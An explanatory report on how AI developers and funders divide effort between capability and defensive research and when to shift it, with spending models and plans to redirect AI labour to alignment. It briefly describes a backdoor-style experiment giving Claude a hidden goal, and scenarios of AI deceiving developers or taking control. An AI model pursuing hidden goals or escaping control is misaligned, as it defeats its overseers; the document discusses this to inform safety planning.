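# Dividing AI research effort between capability and defence, and when to shift it

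## The choice between building stronger AI and using AI for protection

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, governments and funders must decide how to divide research effort between making AI more capable and protecting against its dangers. Capability research includes training new models and finding better methods. Defensive work protects against dangers such as AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, attacks on computer networks and engineered diseases. Both draw on the same people, money and computer chips. The division matters more now that AI systems have begun to do research themselves, since a company can use them to build their own successors or to work on protection. Several plans for handling very powerful AI depend on moving many AI systems to protective work later, before the systems become too powerful to control.

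### The inputs to research

Four inputs can move between capability research and defensive work: human researchers, AI labour (research or other work done by AI systems), compute (the chips and running time used to train models, run experiments and serve users) and money. Some are easier to move than others.

Human researchers are the hardest to move. A company can transfer an engineer to another team within a week, but an expert in language models cannot retrain as a virologist that quickly. The supply of researchers also grows slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year. AI labour is far more flexible. By changing only the instructions, a developer can have the same model look for a faster training method in the morning and for flaws in hospital software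 in the afternoon. A company's supply of AI labour depends on the compute available to run it.

Money buys the other inputs, with some delay, and the leading AI companies already spend most of theirs on compute. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent about $9.7 billion in 2025. About 70 percent of that went to compute, with $4.1 billion for research and development (R&D) and $2.7 billion for serving customers. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the president of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, testified that his company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure.

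Compute has become the common measure of this work because the same chips can train a new model, run an experiment on detecting deception, or answer a customer's question. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore counts research, training and service to users in one total, with Nvidia's H100 chip as the unit. By that measure, OpenAI's compute rose from about 103,000 units at the end of 2023 to about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, and the company divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and serving users. Capability and safety research thus compete with customers for chips, though customers' payments also help to buy the next year's supply. Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.5 billion covered a little under half of its spending.

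The R&D half is spread across many training runs and experiments. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs that produced OpenAI's released models made up about 10 percent of its R&D compute spending in 2024. The rest paid for trial runs at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. They also found low shares at two much smaller Chinese companies, 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, though with wide error bars. A rule for shifting compute from capability to defence would therefore miss most of what a company might redirect if it covered only the big training runs.

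### Four kinds of defensive work

Alignment means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described a typical experiment, which Evan Hubinger was planning at Anthropic. His team would give a version of Claude an open goal, to answer helpfully, and a hidden one, to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. It would then apply the standard training method, in which human ratings steer the model's behaviour, and check whether the hidden goal survived. Even this simple experiment is hard to interpret, because if the training removed the deception, the method might work or the researchers might not have tried hard enough to produce a deceptive model.

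Cyberdefence protects computer systems from intrusion and sabotage. An AI system might read the code of a hospital's record-keeping software, find a flaw that would let an intruder in, and write a repair before an attacker finds the flaw. The hospital must then install the repair to be protected.

Biodefence protects people from natural and engineered disease. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a cofounder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, imagines an outbreak in 2042, when people carry pocket air testers. A software update lets the testers detect the new virus within a day of its sequencing, and enough people put on masks when their testers beep that the outbreak dies away within two months. The scenario also depends on air filters that people had installed years earlier.

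Institutional adaptation covers changes that let governments, companies and the public understand and respond to fast AI progress. Before a crisis, for example, a government might remove rules that make it needlessly hard for officials to use advanced AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates the need for such changes with a thought experiment in which the events of the twentieth century happen ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

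Alignment research takes place largely on an AI company's own chips. The other three also need people outside the company to install, manufacture or adopt something, so extra compute speeds them up less.

### When AI does the research

In automated AI research, AI systems do most or all of the work that human researchers did. No company has reported full automation, but Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI R&D. According to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, the company means that Claude can do most of a task from a broad instruction while a human supervises.

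The case for expecting a sharp change rests on growth rates. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published in March 2025, set out trends in which running a model of a given ability became about ten times cheaper each year, while the stock of chips for running models grew about 2.5 times. Together, these would let the number of AI workers grow about 25-fold a year. Once total AI labour matches human research labour, the whole research effort starts to grow at roughly the AI rate. Better AI may also find better methods, which produce better AI. This feedback loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the performance of the software, and the paper gives this roughly even odds. Very fast progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion. The 25-fold figure is an extrapolation, and slow or expensive experiments would keep actual progress below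 it.

Such growth could shrink safety's share of research even if nobody leaves the safety team. A hypothetical company employs 100 researchers, 6 of them on safety, and has AI labour equivalent to another 10 researchers, all of it in capability research. Safety then has 5.5 percent of the total. If AI labour grows 25-fold a year and all of it stays in capability research, safety's share falls to 1.7 percent after one year and below 0.1 percent after two. If the company instead gave safety 6 percent of its AI labour, safety would have the equivalent of about 380 researchers after two years. Even a constant share might not be enough, depending on how much harder protection becomes as AI grows stronger, which nobody has measured.

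Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) describes how the company used its compute from 13 to 20 July 2026. According to *אנתרופיק מציגה*, a Hebrew report by the Israeli business newspaper Globes, about 6 percent of the compute for AI R&D went to safety. For AI-led R&D the share was about 12 percent. Work led by Claude therefore used a larger share of its compute for safety than the rest of the R&D did, which is the reverse of the pattern in the illustration. However, the figures cover only one week at one company, and the company measured them itself. They also cover only R&D compute, so safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what serves customers, must have been lower.

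Research effort includes compute for experiments as well as labour. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a 2025 projection of how a leading company would use its chips once AI systems do the research, assigns only 5 to 10 percent of compute to running the AI researchers and 35 percent to their experiments. If that is roughly right, a company that assigns a thousand AI researchers to alignment but leaves the compute for experiments with its capability teams has shifted much less of its research effort than the headcount suggests.

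### Differential technological development

The idea of favouring protective inventions over dangerous ones predates current AI systems, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argued that a ban will probably not stop a technology with large commercial potential, because many independent powers can pursue it and enforcement is imperfect. An imperfect ban may work well enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could destroy humanity. People can still influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order, so he recommended slowing the dangerous ones and hastening the beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of the others. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while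 delaying biological weapons. His premise about commercial potential is open to challenge, since law and public opinion help to decide what is profitable.

Bostrom placed superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies especially worth promoting. He granted that it had dangers, but argued that humanity would have to face them at some point anyway, and that an early superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the dangerous interval between new weapons and the defences against them. On this view, capability research is itself partly defensive. Anyone who regards AI as the chief danger will instead place superintelligence among the technologies to hold back. Much of the present disagreement arises because a stronger model is more useful for defence but also more dangerous.

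The entry *Differential progress* in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki later extended the idea from technology to progress of any kind, including institutional adaptation. Buterin made the idea more political in his late 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. Buterin argues for defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up the technologies that favour defence over attack and that spread power instead of concentrating it.

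### Slowing and reallocating

Bostrom's formula combines two actions that a company or a government can take separately, building good things and slowing dangerous work. The criticism Buterin found most compelling relied on this distinction. His critics in the AI safety community said the world could concentrate on building good things if it had 50 years. But they thought it had perhaps three years until AI matches human ability and three more until superintelligence, so it would also have to slow the dangerous work, which requires regulation.

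Slowing capability research and expanding safety research are separate decisions. Suppose a company gives 60 units of compute to capability research, 5 to safety research and 35 to customers. Moving 10 units from customers to safety research triples the compute for safety without slowing capability research. Moving 10 units from capability research to customers slows the advance of the company's models but gives safety research no more compute. Only a transfer from capability research to safety research does both.

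Recent proposals for pacing would deliberately limit how fast frontier AI capability advances, but the compute taken from capability research may not all go to safety research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives example figures in which capability R&D falls from 66 percent of a company's compute to 20 percent, and serving customers takes 51 percent. The remaining 29 percent covers everything else, including safety research, classifiers that watch for misuse, and idle chips. In the economic model in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), moving compute from customers to safety leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, while moving it from capability research delays them and gives safety knowledge more time to grow.

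The bluntest way to slow AI development would be to cut everyone's compute. Buterin suggested that the world should be able to reduce its available compute by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment, in case milder rules such as legal liability prove too weak. Such a cut would also remove most of the AI labour that defenders could use, so its value would depend on what people did with the time. Buterin thinks a year on a wartime footing can be worth a hundred years of complacent work.

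Reallocation is vulnerable to relabelling because much research makes a model both safer and more useful. Dean and Larsen count any compute that improves capability as capability compute, even if it also improves safety. Under a looser definition, a company could report a larger safety share without reallocating any compute.

### How much, when and who

How much to shift to defence depends partly on the total from which the percentage is taken. Six percent of R&D compute is less than six percent of all compute, and a fixed percentage of a fast-growing total grows just as fast. The right figure also differs between defences, because alignment experiments can use a great many chips, whereas stockpiling masks requires factories.

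AI labour that shifts to defence early is weaker and gets less done, but by the time a later shift happens, AI may already be too capable to control. The useful period between those points may be short. It may also be shrinking, given that the nonprofit METR found Anthropic developing its systems around twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

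A company can reassign its own chips to defence tomorrow, but it puts itself at a disadvantage if its rivals do not follow. An agreement among companies raises problems under competition law. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* (2026) reports a lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to lower the quality of their products and slow their improvement. The same newsletter describes an accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Its four voluntary commitments concern internal controls and outside assessment. None of them sets a division of compute, though the accord's provision for regular meetings on safety standards might ease the legal worry. Governments could compel a division by law. Funders can pay for researchers and rent chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together probably had less than half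 of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a foundation or a health ministry could buy compute for defence without taking any from those companies. It would still need their consent to use their strongest models.

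## When work on a future danger is worth most

Before AI systems could do research, researchers at Oxford developed the main arguments about when to spend human labour and money on a future danger. They disagreed about how much to do early, mainly because early work is hard to direct well and nobody knows when the danger will arrive.

### Better aim later, more growth earlier

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered when to work on dangers that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His main reason to wait is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may learn afterwards that another danger was larger, that policy mattered more than technical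 work, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting is one, because a community that trains specialists for one danger when it needs generalists loses more the longer it continues. Self-improvement is another, because a person can use a degree taken at 20 for longer than one taken at 50. Growth can matter even more. Money invested at a few percent a year buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades, and Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He expected such growth to level off once the people most inclined to join had done so, and warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values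 or collapse.

Ord's last consideration is serial depth. Some research may need a long chain of steps that extra people cannot shorten, just as builders cannot put up the third storey of a skyscraper before the second. Ord was least certain of this consideration, and the examples he knew from business suggested starting a couple of years ahead at most.

Ord concluded that the following decade should go mainly to growth, skills and course setting, with more direct research on specific dangers in the decades after that. Early direct research was still worth doing if it showed whether a danger was real, won academic respect for the subject or helped to raise money. This advice depended on a forecast, and Ord cited a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. His decade of growth ended in 2024, so by his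 schedule direct research should now take a larger share.

### A danger with no known date

A median forecast of 2040 still leaves a real chance that AI arrives much earlier. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues that this chance deserves more work than its probability alone suggests. If AI arrives in ten years, only the people already in the field can do much about its safety, whereas if it arrives in 50, many people will have worked on the problem by then, in a richer world. An extra year of work usually adds less when much has already been done, so it counts for more in the early scenario.

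The argument depends on an assumption about how fast returns diminish. Suppose nobody knows whether a problem will take 10 researcher-years or 100,000, and the amount required is equally likely to fall in each tenfold range. Going from 10 to 100 researcher-years then adds as much to the chance of success as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the work done, so one more researcher-year adds an amount proportional to 1/x, where x is the total.

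Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at AI arriving soon (S, within 20 years of 2015) with work aimed at AI arriving later (L, 20 to 70 years away). In his first model, the ratio of their values is

(p_S / p_L) × (n_S / n_L) × (r_L / r_S)

where p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant present work will be once nearsightedness is allowed for, and r is all the work the problem will have received by the time it needs a solution. He asked colleagues for estimates. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which make work on the early scenario about 3.3 times as valuable. His second model assumes that work attracts further work, so that both fields grow exponentially. Future totals then cancel out, and the third factor becomes the ratio of past work on the two problems, with a median of 3. Nearsightedness drops out too, leaving 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. On that model, work on the later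 scenario is worth half as much again as work on the early one. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie somewhere between.

The formulas are more useful than the results, because only five to eight people estimated each input and they disagreed widely. The first model gives a ratio of 0.12 with all the lowest estimates and 153 with all the highest. The likelihood of early AI has also changed since 2015. Someone who now considers the two scenarios equally likely and accepts the other medians would get ratios of 15 and 3, so both models would favour the early scenario.

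Cotton-Barratt also suspected that people avoid such work because they hate looking silly. If a danger with a 1 percent chance of happening never arrives, it will seem in hindsight to have been impossible, and few people want to have spent twenty years on it.

### A worked example

Ord's reason to wait and Cotton-Barratt's reason to hurry fit into one small calculation, whose numbers are purely illustrative. A group has ten units of effort and divides them into an early part a and a late part b. Late effort is k times as productive, because people can aim it better and have better tools. But with probability q the danger comes first and the late effort achieves nothing. Returns diminish as a square root, so four times the effort gives twice the benefit. The group wants to maximise

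√a + (1 − q)√(kb)

At the best split, moving a little effort in either direction gains nothing, so the ratio of late to early effort is b/a = (1 − q)²k. With k = 4 and q = 0.5, the ratio is 1, so the group should spend five units early and five late. With q = 0.2, the ratio is 2.56, so it should spend about 2.8 units early and 7.2 late. The chance of being in time, 1 − q, is squared, so halving it cancels a fourfold gain in productivity. If Ord is right that later research is ten times as valuable, an even split is best when q is about 0.68.

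When returns diminish slowly, it is better to concentrate effort where it is most productive. At k = 4 and q = 0.5, replacing the square root with a power of 0.8 changes the even split to 1.1 units early and 8.9 late. With the logarithm that Cotton-Barratt used, b/a is 1 − q whatever the value of k, so at q = 0.5 the group spends 6.7 units early and 3.3 late. Higher late productivity then adds the same amount however much effort the group has saved, so it is no reason to save more.

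The need to do steps in order can override all of this. If the group can use only three units in the late period, because each step depends on the result of the one before, it should spend seven units early even at q = 0.2. A higher k does not change that unless it also shortens the steps.

If AI raises k to 100 while q stays at 0.5, the best split is 0.4 early and 9.6 late, but at q = 0.9 the best split is even again. k and q may well rise together, if AI is most helpful shortly before it becomes dangerous. Estimates of k also vary. *Should we just wait for research systems/models to get better?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, on a case he called quite optimistic, in which AI makes researchers three times as productive for one year and ten times as productive for another. He assumed that delays and other difficulties might take away half the benefit, leaving about six extra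 years' worth of work. If those are added to the two calendar years, average productivity is about four times normal, far below 100 times.

The formula also assumes that early and late work contribute separately, as studies of two different problems would. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* discusses the common claim that most of the important safety work will happen at "crunch time", shortly before very powerful AI arrives. This is most plausible if early work merely adds to what AI will later contribute. The group would then maximise q√a + (1 − q)√(a + kb), and with k = 4 it should spend only 3.3 units early at q = 0.5 and 0.3 at q = 0.2. If early work instead multiplies the value of late work, for instance by showing which experiments are worth running, the benefit is proportional to √a × √(kb), and an even split is best for any k. Anyone planning to leave alignment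 to future AI systems therefore has to judge whether present work will add to the work of those systems or make it possible.

### A spending schedule for funders

A funder can also let unspent money grow. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, 2022) models this choice for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. In the model, a single funder controls all the money set aside for reducing AI risk, an estimated $4 billion. Each year the funder spends some of it on research and some on influence over AI developers, through personal connections or policy. The rest grows at 20 percent a year at first and later at 8.5 percent.

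Returns on spending diminish steeply. Doubling a year's spending on research adds only 23 percent to that year's growth in research, and doubling spending on influence adds only 15 percent to its growth. Influence also fades quickly, with a half-life of just under three years, and gets more expensive as others compete for it. Research goes out of date at about 3 percent a year. The stocks of research and influence together make up what Cook and Corlouer call preparedness. The chance of a good outcome rises with preparedness along an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. A computer program searches for the spending schedule with the best chance of success, averaged over the dates when AGI might arrive. It discounts each later year by 2 percent to account for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

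The table shows the best average annual spending for 2022 to 2030, as a percentage of the funder's capital. It gives a range where the article's figures differ between passages.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median date 2030 | Median date 2040 | Median date 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25 | 18 | 15 |
| Medium | 30 | 12 | 10 |
| Hard | 35 | 6–8 | 5–9 |

Cook and Corlouer estimated actual spending at no more than 3 percent a year, below every figure in the table. Earlier AGI dates raise the recommended rate of spending at every level of difficulty, and most of all when the problem is hard. One likely reason is the S-shaped curve. A funder who faces a hard problem and a distant date can save until there is enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, but one who expects AGI in 2030 has no time to save.

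The table assumes that the funder knows the roughly 40 other inputs. When the article lets nearly all of them vary at random, the best fixed spending rate is 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best two-stage plan spends about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. These figures come from few samples, but they are a better guide for an uncertain funder than the 35 percent in the corner of the table. A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022), calculates what a funder gains by correcting a mistaken forecast. A funder who is nearly certain of a medium-term date for AGI, then switches to a short-term one and changes the schedule to match, does 40 percent better by the model's measure of success. The opposite correction gains 20 percent, so by these figures expecting AGI too late is the worse mistake.

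Other results are less secure. More than half of the wealth behind Cook and Corlouer's $4 billion figure was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks after the article appeared. In their tests, a funder with much less money saves more of it at first. They also found that both highly serial research and research that many people can do in parallel call for faster spending. They had not expected the serial result and left it for later work.

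They tried adding a "fire alarm", a period of six months or a year in which the funder knows that AGI is about to arrive. The alarm raised the measure of success by 36 or 56 percent and, to their surprise, also made it better to spend faster beforehand. But the equations raise spending to different powers before and during the alarm, so how the two periods compare depends on whether spending is counted in dollars or in millions of dollars. The table avoids this because it assumes no alarm.

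The model is of little use for questions about AI labour. By default it assumes that extra money buys very little research in the last months before AGI, whereas someone planning to hire thousands of AI researchers would expect it to buy a lot. A user can raise the assumed returns by hand. Cook later pointed out that the model leaves out labour altogether.

A second model in the same article is closer to Ord's distinction between growth and direct work. The funder builds up skills, people and trust, then spends this capacity on direct work that soon goes out of date. If the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, the funder does best to spend at most about 3 percent of capacity a year on direct work at first, and to begin the heaviest spending only after the most likely year for AGI. A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this so counterintuitive that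 they thought it might count against the model. Cook and Corlouer explain that capacity is still growing faster than the chance of AGI arriving is falling. Following this schedule means a high chance of acting too late, in return for much more capacity if AGI comes late.

### Saving money for abundant AI labour

These models mostly treat the arrival of very powerful AI as a deadline. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) works out how fast to give away his own savings, explicitly assuming that his money will not matter after that point. William MacAskill and Tom Davidson reject the deadline in a Forethought podcast, *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* They argue that donors should spend most of their money during the intelligence explosion, because by then investments might have grown 10- to 100-fold and AI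 workers could do the jobs that charities now struggle to fill.

In a draft, MacAskill estimated that a large donor might give away 5 percent of the current budget before the end of 2029. A reply from the funding platform Manifund, *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, puts the figure at 30 to 50 percent. It notes that many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their wealth will grow just as fast. In its example, a donor with $1 billion could supply half of this year's funding, or wait until the money has grown to $10 billion and supply 1 percent of a trillion-dollar total. This applies Cotton-Barratt's point about small totals to money. The reply also argues that new organisations need calendar time to find out what works and to earn trust. It adds that handing a foundation's money to AI systems to solve alignment looks like letting AI take over.

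MacAskill shares part of the second worry. He thinks his case might fail if expanding philanthropy depends on learning from the real world one step at a time, which no amount of AI labour could speed up. Cook now guesses that money will probably be useless after superintelligence and leans towards giving faster.

### Revised advice for people

Ord (2026) has also revised his advice. In *Broad Timelines*, he puts his median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, with an 80 percent range of 3 to 100 years from now. He strongly recommends that governments, civil society and academics do more to prepare for an early date. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may have focused too much on early dates and neglected projects that take five years or more to produce results. His example is a book, which needs about five years to have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one in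 five chance of arriving within that time (q = 0.2 in the terms of the worked example), so the book keeps about 80 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Ord also accepts that direct work is worth more now because few people do it, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it remains the best about half the time.

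Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) adds that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on what sort of future follows. Its two estimators judged that future 30 to 50 percent more valuable if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 than if it does by 2027, mainly because very early automation makes it more likely that a few people seize control. Cutting the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. The estimators say they might have ranked the two cases differently on another day.

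Their advice differs for people and for money. Experienced researchers and policymakers can start at once and should probably focus on the early scenario. Funders should focus on a scenario closer to 2035, because tens of billions of dollars are hard to spend well until there are enough projects and trained people to use them.

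## Redirecting AI labour once AI can do AI research

Once AI systems can do most AI research, the companies that run them will have far more research labour than they have today and will have to choose how to use it. Ajeya Cotra thinks as much of it as possible should go to defensive work instead of capability research. Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and has since moved to METR, explained this plan on the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025. According to Cotra, the public safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all contain some version of it, because all three expect AI to do a growing share of the work of making later AI safe.

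Cotra admits that the plan sounds crazy, since it relies on the source of a problem to solve it. But people have done this before with technologies that have many uses. Criminals used cars for drive-by shootings, and the police got cars too. Hackers use computers to break into networks, and defenders use them to watch for intruders and find weak points. She worries that AI may speed up many other technologies at once and leave only a year or so to respond.

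### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), makes a similar case for what he calls "AI for AI safety". He describes two feedback loops. In the first, which would drive an intelligence explosion, AI speeds up capability research. In the second, people safely use AI to improve alignment and other protections, which lets them safely use the next, more capable system for the same purpose. He worries most that the first loop will speed up while the second still depends on human researchers, who are slow and few.

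The second loop works only in a range of capability that Carlsmith calls a "sweet spot", where AI is capable enough to contribute usefully but could not cause a catastrophe that people would be unable to prevent. The upper limit depends partly on people's defences, because better monitoring and tighter computer security let them use a stronger system safely. The window is the time that AI development spends in this range.

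Carlsmith sets a milestone within the range, the "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product, a term from the AI researcher Jan Leike). This is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. So if people could build the superintelligence unaided, they could also build the MVP first and would probably finish sooner with its help. They might be able to build the MVP even if they couldn't build the superintelligence unaided. Humans could keep checking its work and step in only when they found a problem.

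There is some reason to think the range is not empty. Carlsmith expects any AI capable of taking control from humans to be capable of expert alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. Somebody would therefore probably have AI capable of this research for some time before humans lost control. How long is unclear from this argument, and people may not manage to get the AI to do the research safely even if it is capable of it.

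### How long the window might last

Cotra's plan needs a window of months between the automation of AI research and a superintelligence that could easily take over the world. She expects that once AI automates its own research, progress that would otherwise take ten or twenty years might take one or two years, or even six months. Her default estimate for the window is about 12 months, a judgement she gave in the 80,000 Hours interview, where she also mentioned windows of two and six years. The plan also requires people to notice when the window opens, which is one reason she wants companies to report how much of their research AI does.

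If AI became superintelligent within days or weeks of reaching some threshold, nobody would have time to redirect AI labour. Cotra finds roughly this view in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this view, a developer discovers how to build superintelligence at some unpredictable moment, and the resulting AI is so far above humans that it can transform the physical world almost at once. Yudkowsky and Soares would halt AI development and use the time to raise human intelligence, so that smarter people could solve alignment.

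In a 2026 essay on slowing AI, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, expects that improving people's biological brains and then waiting for them to do the research would take more than a decade. Copying human brains into software might eventually give faster results, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on that. He also doubts that a worldwide halt could last for decades. Anyone who gives up on using the window to redirect AI labour therefore has to rely on a long halt, which may be just as hard to achieve.

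Other critics expect no emergency at all. Many economists think AI will, like electricity, television and computers, keep growth in the richest economies near 2 percent a year without raising it. They can explain Cotra's view as a common mistake, since people have often wrongly expected the latest invention to speed everything up. Forecasts of AI's peak effect run from an extra 0.3 percentage points of annual growth to growth of more than 1,000 percent a year. Cotra describes two camps that differ much more in the speed of change they expect than in the speed they want. People who want to accelerate AI often expect its benefits to take 50 or 100 years to spread and would like 35, while people who fear it expect upheaval in perhaps a year and would like ten.

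If the slow forecast is right, a sudden move of AI labour would respond to a false alarm. Cotra had mixed evidence in 2025. In a METR trial, software developers with access to AI finished their tasks more slowly than those without it, though she did not expect this to last. Anthropic later put the share of AI R&D that Claude leads at 26 percent, which fits her expectation better. Economic growth may be a poor guide either way. A reader commenting on a summary of the interview written by its host, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that AI makes video and art so cheaply that an enormous increase in their quantity adds almost nothing to measured output. Growth figures could therefore change little while AI research sped up.

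### Between full speed and a full stop

Cotra considers 12 months far too short. Given a clear warning, she would vote to make the transition at least ten times longer, so that it took 10 or 20 years. She prefers gradual progress over that period to a ten-year pause followed by a jump.

She therefore treats a pause as a matter of degree. On the default path, almost 100 percent of AI labour goes into making AI better and more plentiful, and in a complete pause, 0 percent does. Companies could choose any figure in between and change it repeatedly. The AI labour that leaves capability research becomes available for defence, which gives people something to do during a pause. A little more capability research might even be attractive if it produced AI that was much better at biodefence and that people could still control.

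A simplified example shows how the figure affects both time and labour. Suppose the AI companies together have 100,000 AI workers, each as good as a human expert, and would reach uncontrollable AI in 12 months if all the workers did capability research. Also assume that progress is proportional to the number of workers doing capability research, and that the workforce does not grow.

| AI labour on capability research | Time until AI is uncontrollable | Defensive work done by then |
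|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 12 months | 100 worker-years |
| 88% | 14 months | 14,000 worker-years |
| 50% | 2 years | 100,000 worker-years |
| 10% | 10 years | 900,000 worker-years |

Raising the defensive share from 0.1 to 12 percent multiplies the defensive work by well over a hundred but adds less than two months to the window. That suits work that AI can do entirely on computers, but it does little for a defence with a long lead time, meaning calendar time that extra labour can't shorten. A factory that takes two years to build would come too late. Cotra's ten years corresponds to leaving only a tenth of AI labour on capability research. In practice the workforce would grow, and halving the labour would probably less than halve the speed of progress, so the real windows would be shorter. A company that shifted its AI labour to defence would also gain little time if its rivals kept nearly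 all of theirs on capability research.

Whether ten years is the right length depends on what people lose by waiting. Carlsmith notes that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would end both, another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI enough. The cut needed is about 0.1 percentage points if only humanity's survival matters, and about 1 percentage point if the aim is to keep present people alive. He thinks safety research could easily reduce the risk by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He reports that Bostrom, who counts only the interests of people alive now, favours a delay of a few years at most.

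Enforcement may set a tighter limit. Governments can monitor chips more easily than ideas, but better methods keep reducing the number of chips a developer needs. Carlsmith uses an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A slowdown might reduce the rate, and automated research might raise it. He concludes that an international agreement on compute could hold for at least a few years, which would be the most valuable years for alignment research. The agreement would have to leave enough compute, and access to capable enough models, for AI to do that research.

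### An uneven order of abilities

The plan also needs AI that is good at more than AI research. In Cotra's worst case, the AI can do nothing else. It might resemble AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes very well but has no broader awareness, and it might search almost blindly through training methods until it found one that led straight to superintelligence. People would know for months that an intelligence explosion had begun but have no AI that could help with defence. Wiblin objected that such a narrow system is not very troubling in itself. Cotra thinks the danger comes at the last step, when the narrow system produces a general one.

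She already saw a milder version in 2025, when AI helped her friends who did machine learning research far more than it helped her with writing emails and deciding on grants. She expects AI to be weaker at tasks further from machine learning and software, such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. Fortunately, much alignment research is close to machine learning.

AI's abilities are uneven partly because feedback is faster for some tasks than for others. Developers can quickly check whether a model's code ran or its white paper reads well, and train it on the result. They have no signal that quick for how well it manages thousands of people and robots through a year-long plan. AI might therefore be able to design an excellent protective device but not to help anyone make ten billion of them.

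Even so, capability research may remain easier to automate than alignment research, however hard people work on automating alignment. A reader's comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* observes that developers can ultimately measure capability by revenue, and later by the world's output of chips and electricity, but have to judge alignment by fallible human opinion. They can also try again after a failure in capability research, while a failure of alignment may be final.

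Dangerous abilities might also arrive before protective ones. Wiblin gives the example of a specialised model that learns to design new viruses before any model understands biology, medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures.

Cotra has two answers to these problems. AI that is good at AI research can help train other AI in the missing skills, so a company could spend part of the window building a system for biodefence or moral philosophy. People can also specialise now in whatever AI will do worst or last. Stockpiling masks and vaccines, for example, takes factories and time. Politicians would need years to get used to the idea of a treaty under which the United States and China slow AI down and use it for protection, and the two countries' diplomats would still have to meet and agree. Even pure theory may have the serial depth that Ord described, which limits how much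 a hundred AI systems working in parallel can speed it up.

### Work that people can trust

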